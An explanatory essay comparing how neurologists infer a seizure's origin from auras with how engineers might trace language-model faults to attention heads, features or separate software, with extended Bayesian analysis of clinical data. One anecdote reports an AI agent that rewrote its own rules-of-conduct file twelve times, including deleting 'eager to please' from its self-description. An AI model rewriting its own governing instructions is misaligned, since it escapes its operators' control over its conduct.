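# Epileptic Auras as a Model for Locating Faults Inside AI Systems

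## Epileptic auras, the parts of an AI system, and the question

An epileptic aura is the sensation a person feels as a focal seizure begins, such as a smell, a rising feeling in the stomach, or a tingling hand. Neurologists treat auras as evidence about where in the brain a seizure starts, because different regions produce different sensations when abnormal activity reaches them. Engineers who work with large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have a similar problem when a model misbehaves and they want to know which part of it is responsible.

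*Painful Todd's* (Larkin, Munteanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 21-year-old woman whose seizures began at age nine and persisted despite seven drugs. Her daytime seizures began with a painful sensation across the left half of her body. Her MRI and PET scans looked normal, and scalp electrodes narrowed the source only to the right hemisphere, so her doctors worked from the symptom and listed the areas on the right side known to cause bodily sensations: the supplementary motor area, the parietal lobe and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Surgeons then implanted thirteen thin electrodes to test those areas.

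The recordings showed seizures starting in the right insula. When the doctors passed a small current through one of the contacts there, the woman felt her usual aura in her left arm. They then used heat to destroy the tissue around the contacts in the onset area, and she had no seizures for about a year. Some then came back, though two years on she reported more than 75 per cent fewer seizures that impaired her awareness.

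The aura narrowed the search a great deal, from half the brain to three candidates, but electrodes were needed to choose among them. Could an engineer reason the same way, from what a model does wrong to the part at fault?

### Seizures, auras and semiology

*A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) gives the International League Against Epilepsy's current definitions, which are standard in the field. A focal seizure originates within networks limited to one hemisphere, while a generalized seizure rapidly engages networks on both sides. Because the definition of a focal seizure refers to networks, the starting point can be a small patch of cortex, a wider set of connected areas, or a structure below the cortex. Under this definition, each type of focal seizure also starts in the same place every time and tends to spread along preferred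 routes. Without that regularity, a symptom during one seizure would be poor evidence about the source of a later one.

"Aura" means "breeze" (*Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy*). *The importance of semiological information based on epileptic seizure history* (Wolf, Benbadis and colleagues, 2020) explains that auras are the first symptoms of the seizure itself, though people often take them for a warning that one is coming. An aura that goes no further is itself a small focal seizure that the person experiences and remembers. Neurologists use a separate word, prodrome, for symptoms that habitually come more than a few minutes before a seizure.

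An aura can help locate the source of a seizure because abnormal firing in a particular group of neurons produces it, so what the person feels depends on which neurons are firing. A mere warning might feel the same wherever the trouble was, as a smoke alarm sounds the same for a fire in any room. *When the Music Comes From the Brain* (Rodriguez, Chennu and colleagues, 2024) describes a man of 59 who heard pennies dropping, a passing train, and music that continued after the radio had stopped. He had a tangle of malformed blood vessels in his right temporal lobe, the region that handles hearing. According to *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, auras vary without limit between patients but stay the same within one patient, and they usually last between a few seconds and half a minute.

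Physicians also speak of auras in migraine and fainting. *Seizure semiology* (Beniczky, Tatum and colleagues, 2022), a glossary of seizure symptoms, notes that patients have described them in generalized seizures too. The argument about location concerns auras in focal seizures.

Semiology, the wider term, covers both the signs other people can see, such as a jerking arm, and the symptoms only the patient can feel, in the order they appear. Clinicians record this order with arrows. One example in the practical guide starts with an epigastric aura (a sensation in the upper abdomen), followed by repetitive movements of the left hand together with an abnormal posture of the right arm, and then loss of responsiveness and awareness.

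Specialists differ somewhat on how much weight to give the opening symptom. Wolf and colleagues tell doctors to press patients for the very first perception, because it gives the most insight into the onset zone, and warn that patients tend to start with whatever impressed them most. In the League's position paper, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*, Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025) found the first phenomenon of limited use as a label by itself and prefer the full sequence. The two positions are compatible if one treats the aura as the start of a sequence, as surgical teams do.

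Some researchers have begun to apply this vocabulary to AI. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a full clinical science of AI models, including a "Model Semiology", but acknowledges that the semiology has had little testing and that the framework for treatment is entirely theoretical. The semiology also mistranslates medicine's distinction between signs that the clinician observes and symptoms that the patient reports. It instead separates outward faults, such as biased or invented answers, from internal ones, such as abnormal patterns of activity. An engineer has to measure those internal faults with instruments, which makes them closer to a brain recording than to a patient's report, so the scheme has no obvious place for an aura.

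*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more experimental attempt. The researchers built a map of a language model, modeled on functional brain maps, and compared the model's internal activity during normal and faulty responses, chiefly hallucinations (fluent but false statements). They wanted to know which internal systems are associated with the fault, and whether the pattern of activity could be used to detect it and guide a repair. This work is the groundwork for a symptom map. The clinician's step comes later and goes in the opposite direction, using a new symptom to infer a location.

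### The parts of a language model

We can say that a fault lies in some part of a language model only if we know what the parts are. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard parts of a transformer.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats.

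Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and copies some information from the tokens that score highly. A head might, for instance, link a pronoun to the name it stands for. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Its units are called neurons, though they are only small pieces of arithmetic. Each one responds to some pattern in the incoming vector by adding a vector of its own to the result.

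The running vector that all these blocks read from and add to is the residual stream. If *x* is the stream as it enters a layer, *A* the attention block and *F* the feed-forward block, then the stream that leaves the layer is

x′ = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x)).

The formula omits a rescaling step that real models include, but it shows that each block adds to the stream. The stream's final state is therefore a sum of contributions, which lets researchers estimate how much each head or block contributed. The same property makes faults hard to locate, because whatever an early layer adds is available to every later layer, and a bad contribution can cause errors many layers after it entered.

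A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons (researchers call this superposition). This makes neurons an inconvenient unit of diagnosis, so many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, often a direction spread over many neurons. To find features, researchers commonly train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's dense activity vector as a list of candidate features with only a few active at a time. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector. It is also a reconstruction, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors in it can accumulate until it departs from what the model does.

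Two techniques recur throughout this research.

Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and measuring how the output changes. If a behaviour gets worse, the component was contributing to it under the conditions of the test.

Activation patching means running the model on two inputs and copying one component's activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's output shifts towards that of the first, the output depends on something in the copied activity.

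A well-known 2022 experiment, which Zhang and colleagues use as their illustration, shows how patching works. The researchers gave a model a sentence about the Space Needle that it normally completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the undisturbed activity at one layer and one position at a time to see where the probability recovered. It recovered when they restored early feed-forward blocks at the words "Space Needle" or later attention blocks at the end of the sentence.

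The woman with the painful aura underwent rough equivalents of both procedures. Using current to reproduce her aura resembled patching, because the doctors imposed activity at one site and looked for the effect. The heat lesions were a permanent ablation.

With tools like these, an engineer could in principle test every part of a model in turn. But each test needs its own run of the model, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of components, and Zhang and colleagues judge that an exhaustive search of a large model would take a prohibitive amount of it. Researchers use faster approximations to shortlist candidates before the careful tests. A symptom that reliably shortened the list would help engineers in the same way an aura helps surgeons, who cannot put electrodes everywhere in the brain.

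### Three meanings of "component"

Talk of a "faulty component" can refer to three quite different things, and the prospects for diagnosis need not be the same for each.

A "part" of an AI system can mean a piece of the architecture: a layer, a weight matrix, an attention head, or a neuron. Designers put these in, and each has a fixed location, so anyone with access to the model can find head 7 of layer 12 and switch it off. Training, rather than the designers, determines what that head does, and it may do several things or share one job with other heads.

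"Part" can also mean a learned feature. A feature has at least a proposed meaning, but the feature itself isn't specified in the system's design, so researchers have to find it with tools that may split one feature into several or merge several into one.

It can also mean a separate program in a larger system. A deployed AI product often includes software besides the model, such as a search tool, a store of past conversations, a filter on the output, or files of standing instructions. Jeong opens with an AI agent on a platform called OpenClaw that kept its rules of conduct in a text file, which changed 14 times over 30 days. The human operator made two of the changes and the agent made the other twelve, including one that removed the phrase "eager to please" from its own description. The agent's behaviour changed but the model's weights did not, so an engineer would have found no damaged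 head in the network, while an ordinary comparison of file versions showed every edit. This is a single anecdote, but it fits what engineers know from conventional software, where separate programs have boundaries, logs and versions, and one can usually test them alone. The parts inside a neural network are not so clearly separated.

### What the clinical inference relies on

The reasoning in the woman's case needed a stable map from symptoms to places, a known path from source to symptom, a usable report, and an independent check.

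The map came from other patients. In the glossary by Beniczky, Tatum and colleagues, a painful or thermal sensation on one side of the body is linked to the upper rear part of the opposite insula, while a painless one is linked to the opposite sensory cortex. Such entries change as evidence accumulates. The table in Wolf and colleagues, adapted from a 2001 list, assigns limb pain to the sensory strip of the parietal lobe and the tissue just below it, and leaves out the insula. The entries are also uncertain. *Probabilistic landscape of seizure semiology localizing values* expresses them as odds, and finds that an epigastric aura raises the odds of a temporal lobe source by a factor of about 2.4. Even so, human brains are alike enough that a table compiled from other people was of some use to this patient. Experiments would have to establish whether language models resemble one another that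 closely, or whether one model even keeps a function in one place from task to task.

A map of symptoms can point to the wrong part of the brain if the seizure activity has spread before anyone notices it. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a patient whose seizures consist of violent thrashing, which suggests the frontal lobe, but begin with a brief and unimpressive visual aura. The seizures start in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, and cause the thrashing as they spread. Clinicians can find the origin in such cases because they know the usual routes of spread. They need to find it because the area that produces a symptom may differ from the area that a surgeon must remove to stop the seizures.

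According to Wolf and colleagues, a patient must notice the symptom, store it, remember it, be able to describe it, and share it with the doctor. Any of these steps can fail. During the seizures that her doctors recorded, the woman never pressed the alarm at the start, and she spoke of the pain only afterwards. For AI systems, this requirement divides the question in two, because an engineer could work from a model's outward misbehaviour or from its reports about itself. Most misbehaviour by a model is what medicine calls a sign, since a user can see the false answer or the broken code. An aura is a symptom, known only to the person who has it. Its close counterpart would be a model's accurate statement about a disturbance in its own processing, but a model can produce statements of that form whether or not they are true. An engineer might therefore be able to trace outward faults to components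 even if models' accounts of themselves turned out to be worthless.

A diagnosis based on symptoms is only a good guess until it is checked. On 22 June 1886 the surgeon Victor Horsley and the neurologist Hughlings Jackson decided to operate on a patient guided only by the semiology. The operation tested their prediction, and they found a tuberculous mass where they had expected it. Surgeons no longer work that way, and the League's practical guide states that descriptions of symptoms are not sufficient on their own to guide decisions about surgery. A check can also miss where seizures begin. In the woman's case, recordings from the first thirteen electrodes pointed to an onset in one fold of the insula. On the ninth day the team added two more electrodes, and later seizures turned out to begin in a neighbouring part that the original set had not covered. A surgeon cannot put burnt tissue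 back, but an engineer can ablate an attention head, record the result, restore the head exactly as it was and try the next one.

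## How clinicians infer a brain region from an aura, and how strong the inference is

The practice of inferring a brain region from symptoms began with seizures. In the late 1860s, Hughlings Jackson noticed that some seizures started as a spasm in one part of one side of the body, then spread to neighbouring parts in order. *A robust role for motor cortex* recounts that he connected this march with localised damage in the brains of patients who had died, and proposed that a change in one patch of grey matter had let it fire out of control. The march makes sense if the cortex contains a map of the body, because a disturbance spreading across neighbouring tissue would then reach neighbouring body parts in turn.

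In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig found that applying electric current to a dog's cortex moved different parts of the body depending on where they applied it. *The start and development of epilepsy surgery in Europe* dates Jackson's emphasis on cortical discharges to 1868–1870, before those results appeared, so their experiments independently supported an idea he had drawn from patients. Jackson's cases then influenced his colleague David Ferrier, who, according to *Epilepsy and Neuroscience*, stimulated and removed areas of cortex in his own experiments.

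Jackson held that the starting point of a fit was a sign of the location of what he called the "discharging lesion". According to *Psychomotor seizures, Penfield, Gibbs, Bailey and the development of anterior temporal lobectomy*, he recommended removing that region even if it looked normal. In one of his first operations based on this reasoning, Horsley removed a 3.2-centimetre scar and a border of surrounding cortex, and the patient's seizures stopped.

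Mapping auras required awake people, because animals cannot describe a smell or a memory. Surgeons operating under local anaesthetic could touch the exposed cortex with an electrode and ask the patient what happened. Wilder Penfield did the best-known work of this kind, and in the 1950s he and Herbert Jasper reported that applying current to Heschl's gyrus, a fold on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, made patients hear sounds. Doerrfuss, Zimmermann and Holtkamp (2026), in *Ictal semiology in lateral temporal epilepsy*, note that this happened especially in patients whose own seizures began with sounds. The map therefore draws on both seizures whose origin was later confirmed and sensations that surgeons produced on purpose, and these two sources do not always agree.

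### The main auras and their regions

Strictly speaking, an aura locates the symptomatogenic zone, the area whose activation produces the symptom. This can differ from the epileptogenic zone, which surgeons must remove or disconnect for the seizures to stop, as the case of violent thrashing showed. Even so, Schuele, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Seminars in epileptology*, call careful assessment of semiology "key" to finding the epileptogenic zone.

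In *Seizure Semiology: Its Value and Limitations in Localizing the Epileptogenic Zone*, Tufenkjian and Lüders (2012) describe what makes a symptom useful for localization. Different observers should be able to recognise it and agree on it. It should occur first or very early in the seizure, since later symptoms are more likely to reflect spread. Its symptomatogenic zone should be well documented, ideally by evidence that electrical stimulation there reproduces the symptom. Common auras vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

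Flashing or coloured lights are a good guide to where a seizure starts. They come from the primary visual cortex in the occipital lobe and the area next to it. Many patients see the lights in front of both eyes, which doesn't show which hemisphere they come from. If the lights stay in one half of the field of view, the source is in the opposite hemisphere. Some patients can also tell whether the lights are in the upper or lower half. Formed scenes and visual illusions more often involve association cortex (areas that combine and interpret signals) where the parietal and temporal lobes meet.

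A plain buzz or noise points to Heschl's gyrus, as Penfield and Jasper's patients suggest. It is hard to infer which side of the brain is involved, because patients usually struggle to say which ear the sound is in, and Tufenkjian and Lüders warn that the answer is unreliable even when a patient gives one.

Tingling or numbness in one hand usually comes from the primary sensory cortex of the opposite hemisphere. More widespread sensations, on both sides of the body, can come from the supplementary sensorimotor area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, or from a second sensory area in the fold above the temporal lobe. *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* summarises a German series of 75 patients in which one-sided limb auras indicated the location of the focus more reliably than other auras did. Forty-four patients felt the aura in the limbs of one side, and scalp recordings placed the focus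 in the central and parietal region in 36 of them (82 per cent). Of the other 31, who felt it on both sides or in the trunk, only 12 (39 per cent) had a focus there. The rest had foci at the top of the head, in the temporal lobe or in no clear location. Even one-sided tingling can be misleading, because weak activation of the motor cortex can cause muscle contractions too slight to move the limb, which the patient may feel as tingling.

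A rising feeling in the stomach is among the most familiar auras. Patients compare it to butterflies, nausea, or a lift going down. It starts in the pit of the stomach and may climb to the chest, throat or face, and by the time it reaches the neck or face the patient almost always loses consciousness. Van Buren put balloons into patients' stomachs to see whether the stomach itself was moving and found no change during most auras, which suggests that the feeling originates in the brain. Its usual source is the temporal lobe, but electrically stimulating the insula reproduces it most closely. Doctors have also produced it by stimulating the inner temporal lobe and several deeper structures, but Tufenkjian and Lüders point out that the current in those experiments may have set off activity that spread elsewhere. The League's glossary, by Beniczky and colleagues, counts the stomach aura as a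 temporal lobe sign "mainly when followed by automatisms", meaning aimless repeated movements such as lip-smacking or fumbling.

Auras of smell, nearly always unpleasant, are also associated with the inner temporal lobe, and a fairly high proportion of patients who have them have tumours involving the amygdala. The glossary lists two other possible sources, the underside of the frontal lobe and the rear of the insula. A smell does not indicate which side of the brain is involved.

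Déjà vu is also associated with the inner temporal lobe. *Non-ictal, interictal and ictal déjà vu*, a systematic review, reports that stimulation evokes it most often in the entorhinal cortex, a strip beside the hippocampus, and less often in the hippocampus and amygdala. Stimulation of the insula has also produced it. It makes no significant difference whether the seizures come from the left or the right. None of the stimulation studies in the review reported surgical outcomes, so they show where stimulation can produce déjà vu but don't confirm that the patients' seizures began there.

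### Why simple sensations localise better than complex ones

The auras near the top of that list are simple sensations, and the locations become vaguer as the experiences become more complex. Simple sensations are easier to localise because a position in primary sensory cortex corresponds to a position on the skin or in the field of view, so where a patient feels or sees the sensation gives information about where the activity is. Déjà vu has no such position, and it also seems to need several connected areas working together, so a seizure could enter the network at more than one point. *Functional Topography of Auditory Areas Derived From the Combination of Electrophysiological Recordings* draws the same contrast from stimulation work, where effects from primary sensory areas localise better than effects from association areas, which engage whole networks.

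A larger study supports this. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) analysed ten years of stimulation at one hospital, covering 1,537 sites in 67 patients. They left out sites with epileptic activity, so the results describe ordinary tissue. At each site a neurologist raised the current until the patient noticed something or the current reached the safe limit. Patients noticed an effect at 55 per cent of sites in the network for movement and touch and 52 per cent in the visual network, but at only 24 per cent in the limbic network, which deals with emotion and memory, and 21 per cent in the default network, which is most active when people are remembering or letting their minds wander. Patients also reported an effect in 11 of 116 sham stimulations, which used no current, and five of those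 11 reports came from one patient, so imagination explains little of the pattern.

A symptom can still be a good guide to its source when the response rate is low, since a rare experience could come from only one place. But Fox and colleagues found that the effects also grew more varied and complex as the response rate fell. Visual cortex tends to produce lights, while limbic cortex often produces nothing, and its effects are harder to predict when they do occur.

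Experiences that resemble memories pose a further difficulty. Surgeons have known since the late 1930s that current applied to the brain can make an awake patient describe a flash of the past. The obvious explanation is that the current triggers the retrieval of a real memory. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) discusses another explanation, in which the current produces some mental event that the patient mistakes for a memory, partly because of the conversation with the surgeon. If that is right, the content of the experience depends heavily on interpretation, and doctors should be cautious about inferring an anatomical location from it.

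However, even a simple aura may not help locate a seizure's source. Some patients report only a strange feeling all over the body. Tufenkjian and Lüders hold that such sensations have no localising value and that doctors should not class them as somatosensory auras. Unlike a tingling thumb, which corresponds to one small strip of the body map, a feeling everywhere corresponds to no particular strip. It could still help locate the source if it occurred more often with seizures from one region than from another, but nobody has shown that it does.

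### Bayes' rule and reverse inference

That last remark is a consequence of Bayes' rule, which says how a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let R stand for "the seizures come from this region" and S for "the patient has this symptom". Then

P(R | S) = P(S | R) × P(R) / P(S).

The doctor wants to know P(R | S), the probability that a patient's seizures come from region R given symptom S. P(S | R), the symptom rate, is how often people with seizures from that region have the symptom. P(R), the base rate, is how often seizures come from that region, regardless of symptoms. P(S) is how common the symptom is among all patients with seizures.

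The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the symptom = odds before × P(S | R) / P(S | not R).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, as it presumably would for a vague whole-body sensation, the odds don't change.

An aura can be more typical of one brain region but more likely to come from another, if epilepsy in the other region is much more common. *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* describes a Korean series in which 13 of 40 patients with parietal lobe epilepsy (32.5 per cent) had somatosensory auras, such as tingling. In a series of 333 people who had surgery for temporal lobe epilepsy, 26 (7.8 per cent) had them. These auras are thus about four times as common in parietal lobe epilepsy. In a hypothetical clinic with 60 temporal lobe patients and 10 parietal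 lobe patients, those rates would produce about five temporal lobe patients with somatosensory auras and about three parietal lobe patients. A doctor there who knew only that a patient had such an aura would still have reason to favour the temporal lobe, but with much less confidence than before learning of the aura.

A symptom can also be highly specific and yet be weak evidence for a region. Doerrfuss and colleagues pooled studies that compared seizures from the outer (lateral) and inner (mesial) parts of the temporal lobe, and found that an auditory aura had a specificity of 98 per cent for the outer part, meaning that only 2 per cent of patients with inner temporal seizures had one. But only 6 per cent of patients with outer temporal seizures had one, so the likelihood ratio is 6 divided by 2, or 3. Even that figure is uncertain, because it rests on two studies with 83 patients between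 them, and in one of these auditory auras were more common in the inner temporal group (12.9 per cent against less than 7). The stomach aura distinguishes the two parts better. The same team estimates that about 38 per cent of patients with inner temporal seizures have it and about 7 per cent of those with outer ones, a ratio of more than 5 in favour of the inner part.

The usual error is to confuse P(S | R) with P(R | S). *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes a version of this error that had become common among neuroimaging researchers. They would see activity in a brain area during a task, recall that other studies had found that area active during, say, reward, and conclude that the task was rewarding. Poldrack calls this reverse inference. It is not deductively valid, because the area may be active during many other processes.

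Poldrack tried to measure the strength of the inference using Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, Broca's area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19 per cent) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8 per cent). Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a task involves language by about 2.3, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. That is weak evidence by a convention Poldrack cites, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

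The researchers Poldrack discusses reasoned from a brain region to a mental process, and a doctor reasons from an experience to a region. The logic is the same, and Poldrack notes that the problem affects inferences from any observable data, including behaviour. In epilepsy, stimulation results can lead to this error. One French team found that current produced bodily sensations at a rate of 93.5 per cent in the primary sensory area, 83 per cent in the second sensory area and 64 per cent in the insula. All three areas can therefore produce the symptom, but whether any one of them is the likely source of a patient's tingling also depends on how often seizures start in each area and how often seizures from everywhere else cause tingling. Measuring those frequencies requires counting patients.

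### Counting patients: the Semio2Brain study

The largest count so far is in *Probabilistic landscape of seizure semiology localizing values* (Alim-Marvasti, Romagnoli and colleagues, 2022). Its open database, Semio2Brain, contains 11,230 data points from 309 articles published from 1954 onwards, covering 4,643 patients. Each data point links a symptom or sign in one patient to a brain region.

The team accepted a case only if evidence other than the symptoms showed where the seizures began. Either the patient had been free of seizures for at least a year after surgery, or brain imaging and electrical recordings pointed to the same location, or doctors had located the source with electrodes inside the skull or by stimulating the cortex. The new database therefore avoids the circular reasoning of earlier attempts, which had often relied on expert opinion about which region a symptom comes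 from and then used the result to show that the symptom comes from that region.

Published data overrepresent the temporal lobe. Surgeons operate there more than on any other part of the brain, because seizures start there most often and surgery there works best, and they write papers about those patients. In a paper on 100 people who had temporal lobe surgery, every reported source will be temporal, whatever the symptoms were. Alim-Marvasti and colleagues therefore labelled every study that had chosen its patients by brain region, and every stimulation study, since stimulation also starts from a chosen region. Three quarters of the data points from these studies were temporal. When the team kept only studies that had started from symptoms or from unselected patients, the temporal lobe's share of all sources fell from 66 per cent to 44 per cent. The frontal lobe accounted for 31 per cent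 of the filtered data.

For some signs, the unfiltered data would have led a doctor to suspect the wrong lobe. In the full data, 48 per cent of tonic seizures, in which the limbs or trunk stiffen, came from the temporal lobe and 29 per cent from the frontal lobe. In the filtered data, 20 per cent came from the temporal lobe and 54 per cent from the frontal lobe.

The team then calculated an odds ratio for each common symptom or sign. This is the odds that a given region is the source when that symptom is present, divided by the odds for all the other symptoms and signs in the database. A ratio of 1 means the symptom is not evidence for or against that region. For the stomach (epigastric) aura and the temporal lobe, the ratio is the factor of 2.4 mentioned earlier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.9 to 2.9.

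Combining this with the corrected base rate gives a rough probability:

odds before: 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 0.79

odds after: 0.79 × 2.4 ≈ 1.9

probability: 1.9 / 2.9 ≈ 65%.

So a doctor who starts with a 44 per cent probability for the temporal lobe should raise it to about 65 per cent if the patient reports a rising feeling in the stomach. The confidence interval gives a range of about 60 to 70 per cent. The result is also approximate because Bayes' rule applies a likelihood ratio to the overall base rate, but the published ratio compares the stomach aura with all other signs. The calculation should therefore start from the temporal lobe's share among those other signs. Stomach auras make up only 6.1 per cent of the filtered data, so this correction lowers the result by about one percentage point.

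A bigger discrepancy is that the paper is inconsistent about the source of its direct figure, that 83 per cent of stomach auras came from the temporal lobe. The abstract says this figure is not corrected for publication bias, but the results section attributes it to the filtered studies and adds that the two sets of data gave similar answers for this aura. The arithmetic fits the abstract better, since applying the odds ratio of 2.4 to the uncorrected base rate of 66 per cent gives 82 per cent. If the results section is right, the odds ratio looks too low. Either way, a stomach aura probably comes from the temporal lobe, but the chance that it comes from elsewhere is still roughly one in six to one in three.

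The results for other symptoms show how differently a percentage and an odds ratio can behave. The percentages below come from the filtered studies.

| Symptom or sign | Where the seizures came from | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Somatosensory aura (tingling, touch) | parietal 38%, temporal 31%, frontal 23% | parietal 7.6 (5.1–11.3) |
| Olfactory aura (smells) | temporal 40%, parietal 28%, frontal 21% | parietal 4.6 (3.2–6.5) |
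| Tonic seizure (stiffening) | frontal 54%, temporal 20% | frontal 3.0 (2.4–3.7) |
| Head version (forced turning of the head) | temporal 46%, frontal 33% | frontal 0.9 (0.7–1.2) |

Tingling has by far the highest ratio in the table, and on Poldrack's scale it would count as moderate evidence. Even so, well under half of the patients who report it have parietal seizures. As in the imaginary clinic, parietal seizures are uncommon to begin with, so even after a large increase in the odds, another lobe is still the more likely source.

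The traditional map assigns smell auras mainly to the inner temporal lobe, and the temporal lobe is their most frequent source, at 40 per cent. But that is slightly below its base rate of 44 per cent, so on these figures a smell does not favour the temporal lobe. It does raise the odds for the parietal lobe and, by a factor of 3.8, for the insula. One review of mixed literature is too little evidence to revise the map, but the traditional association seems to come partly from the large number of temporal lobe patients.

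Head version, a forced turn of the head as if to look over the shoulder, is the clearest example. Neurologists have long associated it with the frontal lobe, which contains the area that drives the movement, the frontal eye field. But its odds ratio for a frontal source is 0.9, with an interval that includes 1, so knowing about the sign does not change the probability of a frontal source. The frontal lobe is the source in 33 per cent of patients with the sign, against 31 per cent of all patients. Presumably seizures that start in many places spread to the frontal eye field. The sign remains valuable as a guide to which hemisphere is involved, and Tufenkjian and Lüders rate it highly for this.

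Filtering can understate a region's role, as the insula illustrates. In the full data, the insula was a source in 59 per cent of somatosensory auras. In the filtered data, the three lobes in the table together account for 92 per cent, and the insula's odds ratio of 1.9 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Part of the drop is appropriate, because studies that stimulate the insula will naturally find insular sensations. But Alim-Marvasti and colleagues also suspect that doctors detect insular epilepsy mainly when they already have strong reason to look for it. The woman with the painful aura might have entered a database like this one under another region, or not at all, if her doctors had not put electrodes in her insula.

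Many of the articles in the database listed a patient's symptoms without giving their order, so the team could not always separate first symptoms from later ones, which probably makes the figures for auras less reliable. The published ratios also cover only one symptom at a time. Bayes' rule can handle a sequence, but multiplying the separate ratios is valid only if each symptom is independent of the others once the region is known. Stomach auras followed by lip-smacking are common in temporal lobe seizures, and multiplying their ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

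### What the same sum would need for an AI system

To reason this way about a language model, an engineer would need both kinds of number. The base rate for each component is how often failures in models of that type turned out to come from a fault in that component. The symptom rate is how often damage to that component leads to the failure in question, and how often damage elsewhere leads to the same failure.

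Symptom rates are easier to obtain than base rates, because researchers can ablate or otherwise damage components and record what goes wrong. These experiments cannot supply base rates, since the researcher chooses which component to damage. Base rates would have to come from failures that arose on their own and whose cause someone had confirmed independently, for instance by a repair that worked. These cases would also need the filter that Alim-Marvasti and colleagues applied, because if most published investigations of misbehaving models began by choosing attention heads to examine, attention heads would dominate the record for the same reason that temporal lobes do.

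The strength of the inference also depends on the number of candidates. Semio2Brain divides the brain into seven main regions, so a factor of two or three can move a region from possible to probable. Suppose an engineer must choose among 1,000 attention heads, each equally likely to be at fault, and sees a failure that is as informative about one head as tingling is about the parietal lobe. That factor of 7.6 would raise the head's probability from 0.1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Raising it to 50 per cent would take a factor of about 1,000. Symptoms of ordinary strength are more likely to help with broader questions, such as whether the fault is in the model or in its search tool.

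## When an aura points to the wrong region, and how clinicians check

The counts in *Probabilistic landscape of seizure semiology localizing values* leave a real chance that a seizure with a stomach aura began outside the temporal lobe. The symptom map can still be right in such cases, because the seizure may well have spread to the temporal lobe and produced the feeling there.

Surgical teams therefore distinguish the symptomatogenic zone from the epileptogenic zone. *Electrical Stimulation-Induced Seizures and Breathing Dysfunction*, following Rosenow and Lüders, adds a third, the seizure onset zone, which is the cortex where seizures start.

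Electrodes can reveal the onset zone if they are in the right place. No test shows the epileptogenic zone, so doctors infer it from everything else and learn whether they were right when they see if the seizures stop after surgery. It can also be larger than the onset zone. *Pediatric Epilepsy Surgery* notes that lasting relief may require removing cortex that the seizure recruits along its usual route, as well as the place where it starts. (Engineers have found a similar gap in language models, between the site where they locate a behaviour and the site where a change repairs it.)

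### From a silent start to the first symptom

Activity in much of the cortex, including most of the limbic sites that Fox and colleagues stimulated, produces nothing a person notices.

Suppose a group of neurons in an area like that starts firing in fast rhythmic bursts. The person feels nothing at first. The activity spreads along existing connections to other regions, one at a time or several at once, as *Controlling seizure propagation in large-scale brain networks* describes. The first symptom appears when the seizure reaches a region whose activity the person can notice, and that region determines what the symptom is like. The place where the seizure began may be quiet by then, because the seizure can keep spreading after the original burst ends. If the activity never leaves its starting area, the person may have no symptoms.

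*Seizure freedom after resection of a temporal choroidal fissure cyst* includes recordings of such a delay. Doctors had placed seven electrodes in the right frontal and temporal region of a patient's brain and one in the left temporal lobe. During seizures in sleep, the earliest electrical change came from the rear of the right hippocampus, and contacts in the insula and the frontal lobe joined in early. The activity then moved through the front of the hippocampus and the cortex beside it to the supplementary motor area, and finally crossed to the other hemisphere. The first outward sign came 15 to 17 seconds after the electrical onset. The patient's head turned to the left and both arms stiffened, which a doctor would more readily associate with the frontal lobe than with the hippocampus. Yet the seizures stopped after surgeons removed a cyst from the temporal lobe. (The patient was asleep,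 so nobody knows whether an aura would have come sooner.)

Doctors give the earliest symptom the most weight because seizure activity from many different starting points can reach the same region. Stiffening late in a seizure, for example, mostly shows that the activity has reached the motor areas. Even the first symptom may appear after the activity has spread somewhat.

### Stomach auras and the insula

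*Surgical Prognostic Value of Epileptic Aura Based on History and Electrical Stimulation*, by Moon, Chung and Lee in Seoul, covers 300 people who had recordings from inside the skull and then surgery. Thirty-six had stomach auras, and 24 of these had temporal lobe epilepsy. Of the other twelve, four had occipital, three frontal and two parietal lobe epilepsy, and three had seizures involving both the frontal and temporal lobes. The classification had no category for the insula, so any insular cases must have been assigned to another category.

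A frontal seizure could cause an abdominal aura by spreading to a region that produces visceral feelings. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* advises doctors to suspect the inner temporal lobe and the area in and around the insula when a patient reports such a feeling. Whether the feeling is painful may offer a further clue. *Focal epilepsy with ictal abdominal pain* cites a series of 25 patients in which pain was present in 5 per cent of abdominal auras in temporal lobe epilepsy but 50 per cent in frontal lobe epilepsy. Because the series was so small, the frontal figure may come from very few people.

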